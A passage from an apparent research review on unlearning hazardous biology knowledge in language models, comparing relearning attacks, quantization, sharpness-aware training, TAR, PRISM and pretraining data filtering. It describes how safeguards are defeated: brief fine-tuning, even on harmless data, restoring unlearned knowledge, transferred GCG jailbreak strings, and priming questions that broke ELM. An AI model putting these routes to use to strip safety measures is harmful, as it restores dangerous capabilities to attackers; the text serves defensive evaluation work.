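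Lower precision is worth testing because people who download a model often compress its weights to run it on cheaper hardware. Lowering the precision recovered no unlearned knowledge on WMDP. In a test on memorised book text, however, compressing the weights to 4 bits raised the score of a model unlearned with NPO from 2.1 to 30.3 out of 100 on questions about the unlearned book.

### Training against relearning

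Several groups have tried to build resistance to relearning into unlearning itself. A common approach borrows sharpness-aware minimization, a training technique that looks for weights where small changes make little difference. Write ℓ(θ) for the forget loss, which is low when the model has unlearned well, and δ for a change to the weights θ. The developer minimises the worst loss that any change up to size ρ could cause, which for small ρ is approximately

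$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell(\theta+\delta)\;\approx\;\ell(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta)\rVert$$

The last term penalises a steep slope. If the slope is 2, an attacker who moves the weights by 0.1 in the worst direction raises the loss by about 0.2. If training has reduced the slope to 0.5, the same move raises the loss by only about 0.05. The approximation holds only close to the starting point, and an attacker can keep training until the weights have moved well beyond ρ.

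In Fan and colleagues' comparison, adding this technique to NPO improved robustness, as did most of the other methods designed to do so. One of these, TAR, simulates tampering during training. The TAR model gave no correct free-form answers to the hazardous questions, but it was also markedly worse than the RMU model at following instructions and solving mathematics problems.

PRISM combines the same technique with its probe. Yan and colleagues measured relearning on a model that had memorised the Harry Potter books, scoring it separately on reciting passages and answering questions about the story. After 100 steps of relearning, the recitation score was 6.8 for PRISM and 20.6 for plain NPO, but the question-answering scores were almost equal, at 33.0 and 34.1. Task Vector, a method that had hardly unlearned anything, scored 34.3 on the same questions, so relearning had restored essentially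 all the facts of the story. PRISM delayed the return of exact wording, which matters for copyright. For dangerous instructions the facts matter more, because an attacker doesn't need the original sentences.

### Models that never learned the material

All these tests would be easier to interpret with a comparison model that had never learned the hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on filtered data. They built a list of 6,178 technical terms associated with hazardous biology. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the training documents. A gentler filter passed such documents to a classifier that could let them through. The most thorough filtering added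 less than 1% to the computation required.

On the questions without obvious shortcuts, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the filtered ones between 34.0% and 36.8%. When the models couldn't compare the options, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered ones 24.4% to 26.8%, about the level of guessing. Filtering left general ability practically unchanged. The filtered models may have beaten chance on the first test because of shortcuts the researchers hadn't caught, or because they knew ordinary biology.

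Fine-tuning revealed a difference between filtered and unlearned models. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and the models remained resistant to this training. In earlier research, fine-tuning had undone unlearning and similar safeguards within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text made Circuit Breaker fail rapidly, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

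This provides the missing control for the relearning test. If 100 steps on the forget set could teach a model hazardous biology from nothing, the filtered models should have learned it early in their 10,000 steps. They didn't, so the model in Fan and colleagues' experiment most likely recovered old knowledge. The comparison isn't exact, because Qwen2.5 14B is larger and far better trained than the filtered models and probably learns faster. An exact test would fine-tune an unlearned model and a filtered model of the same design on the same text. If they learned at the same speed, that would be good evidence that unlearning had removed the knowledge, and would come close to the strict definition of unlearning as matching a model trained without the forget set. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers can run this experiment.

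When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, models trained on filtered data still used it well. The Circuit Breaker defence prevented this, and a model with both defences did best overall, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. However, an attacker who already has the passage gains less from the model.

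Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge in the narrow sense of specific facts. Other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from the training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a filter can catch precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of documents, while a model can learn the tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests from almost any text. If they are right, no filter would have prevented many of the harmful answers in ordinary jailbreak tests, including the propaganda and harassment that unlearning also handles badly.

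### Whether hiding the knowledge is enough

Suppression could still be enough for a company whose customers can only send text to its model. On Llama 3, attacks that used only conversation recovered almost nothing, and Safe Unlearning's low attack success rates came mostly from tests of text-based attacks.

Suppression protects a hosted model only if no prompt recovers the knowledge, and a few dozen failed attempts don't establish that. ELM looked as secure as the other methods until someone put harmless biology questions before the test questions. Attackers can also run GCG on an open model and send the resulting strings to a closed one, since some strings work on several models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* accepts suppression as a defence against casual users but not against people who search systematically, and it calls for true forgetting of hazardous knowledge. That standard is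 stricter than a hosted service needs if it also filters inputs and outputs, watches for repeated attempts and can replace the model when an attack appears. For such a service, suppression is one more obstacle to attackers, and it should be judged by how often adaptive attacks succeed against the whole system.

A company that lets customers fine-tune its hosted model gives them part of what they need to restore the unlearned knowledge, even if it never shows them the weights. Given the results on unrelated data, screening customers' training examples for harmful content would not be enough, because a file of harmless sentence pairs could undo the unlearning.

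Suppression is a weak defence for a model with public weights, because the developer can't filter the answers, see the attempts or recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and at that rate 100 training steps would take about ten minutes. Even their filtered models only make the attack harder. They concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run many more, and they expect the main obstacle to be obtaining good training text, since the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

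None of these studies tested Safe Unlearning itself. NPO uses the same formula, but the researchers applied it to scientific text, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained on harmful questions and answers and added refusals. Those differences might make the suppression harder or easier to undo. Because the training code is public, a developer could find out which in a day by fine-tuning a Safe Unlearning model on ordinary data and rerunning the original jailbreak test.
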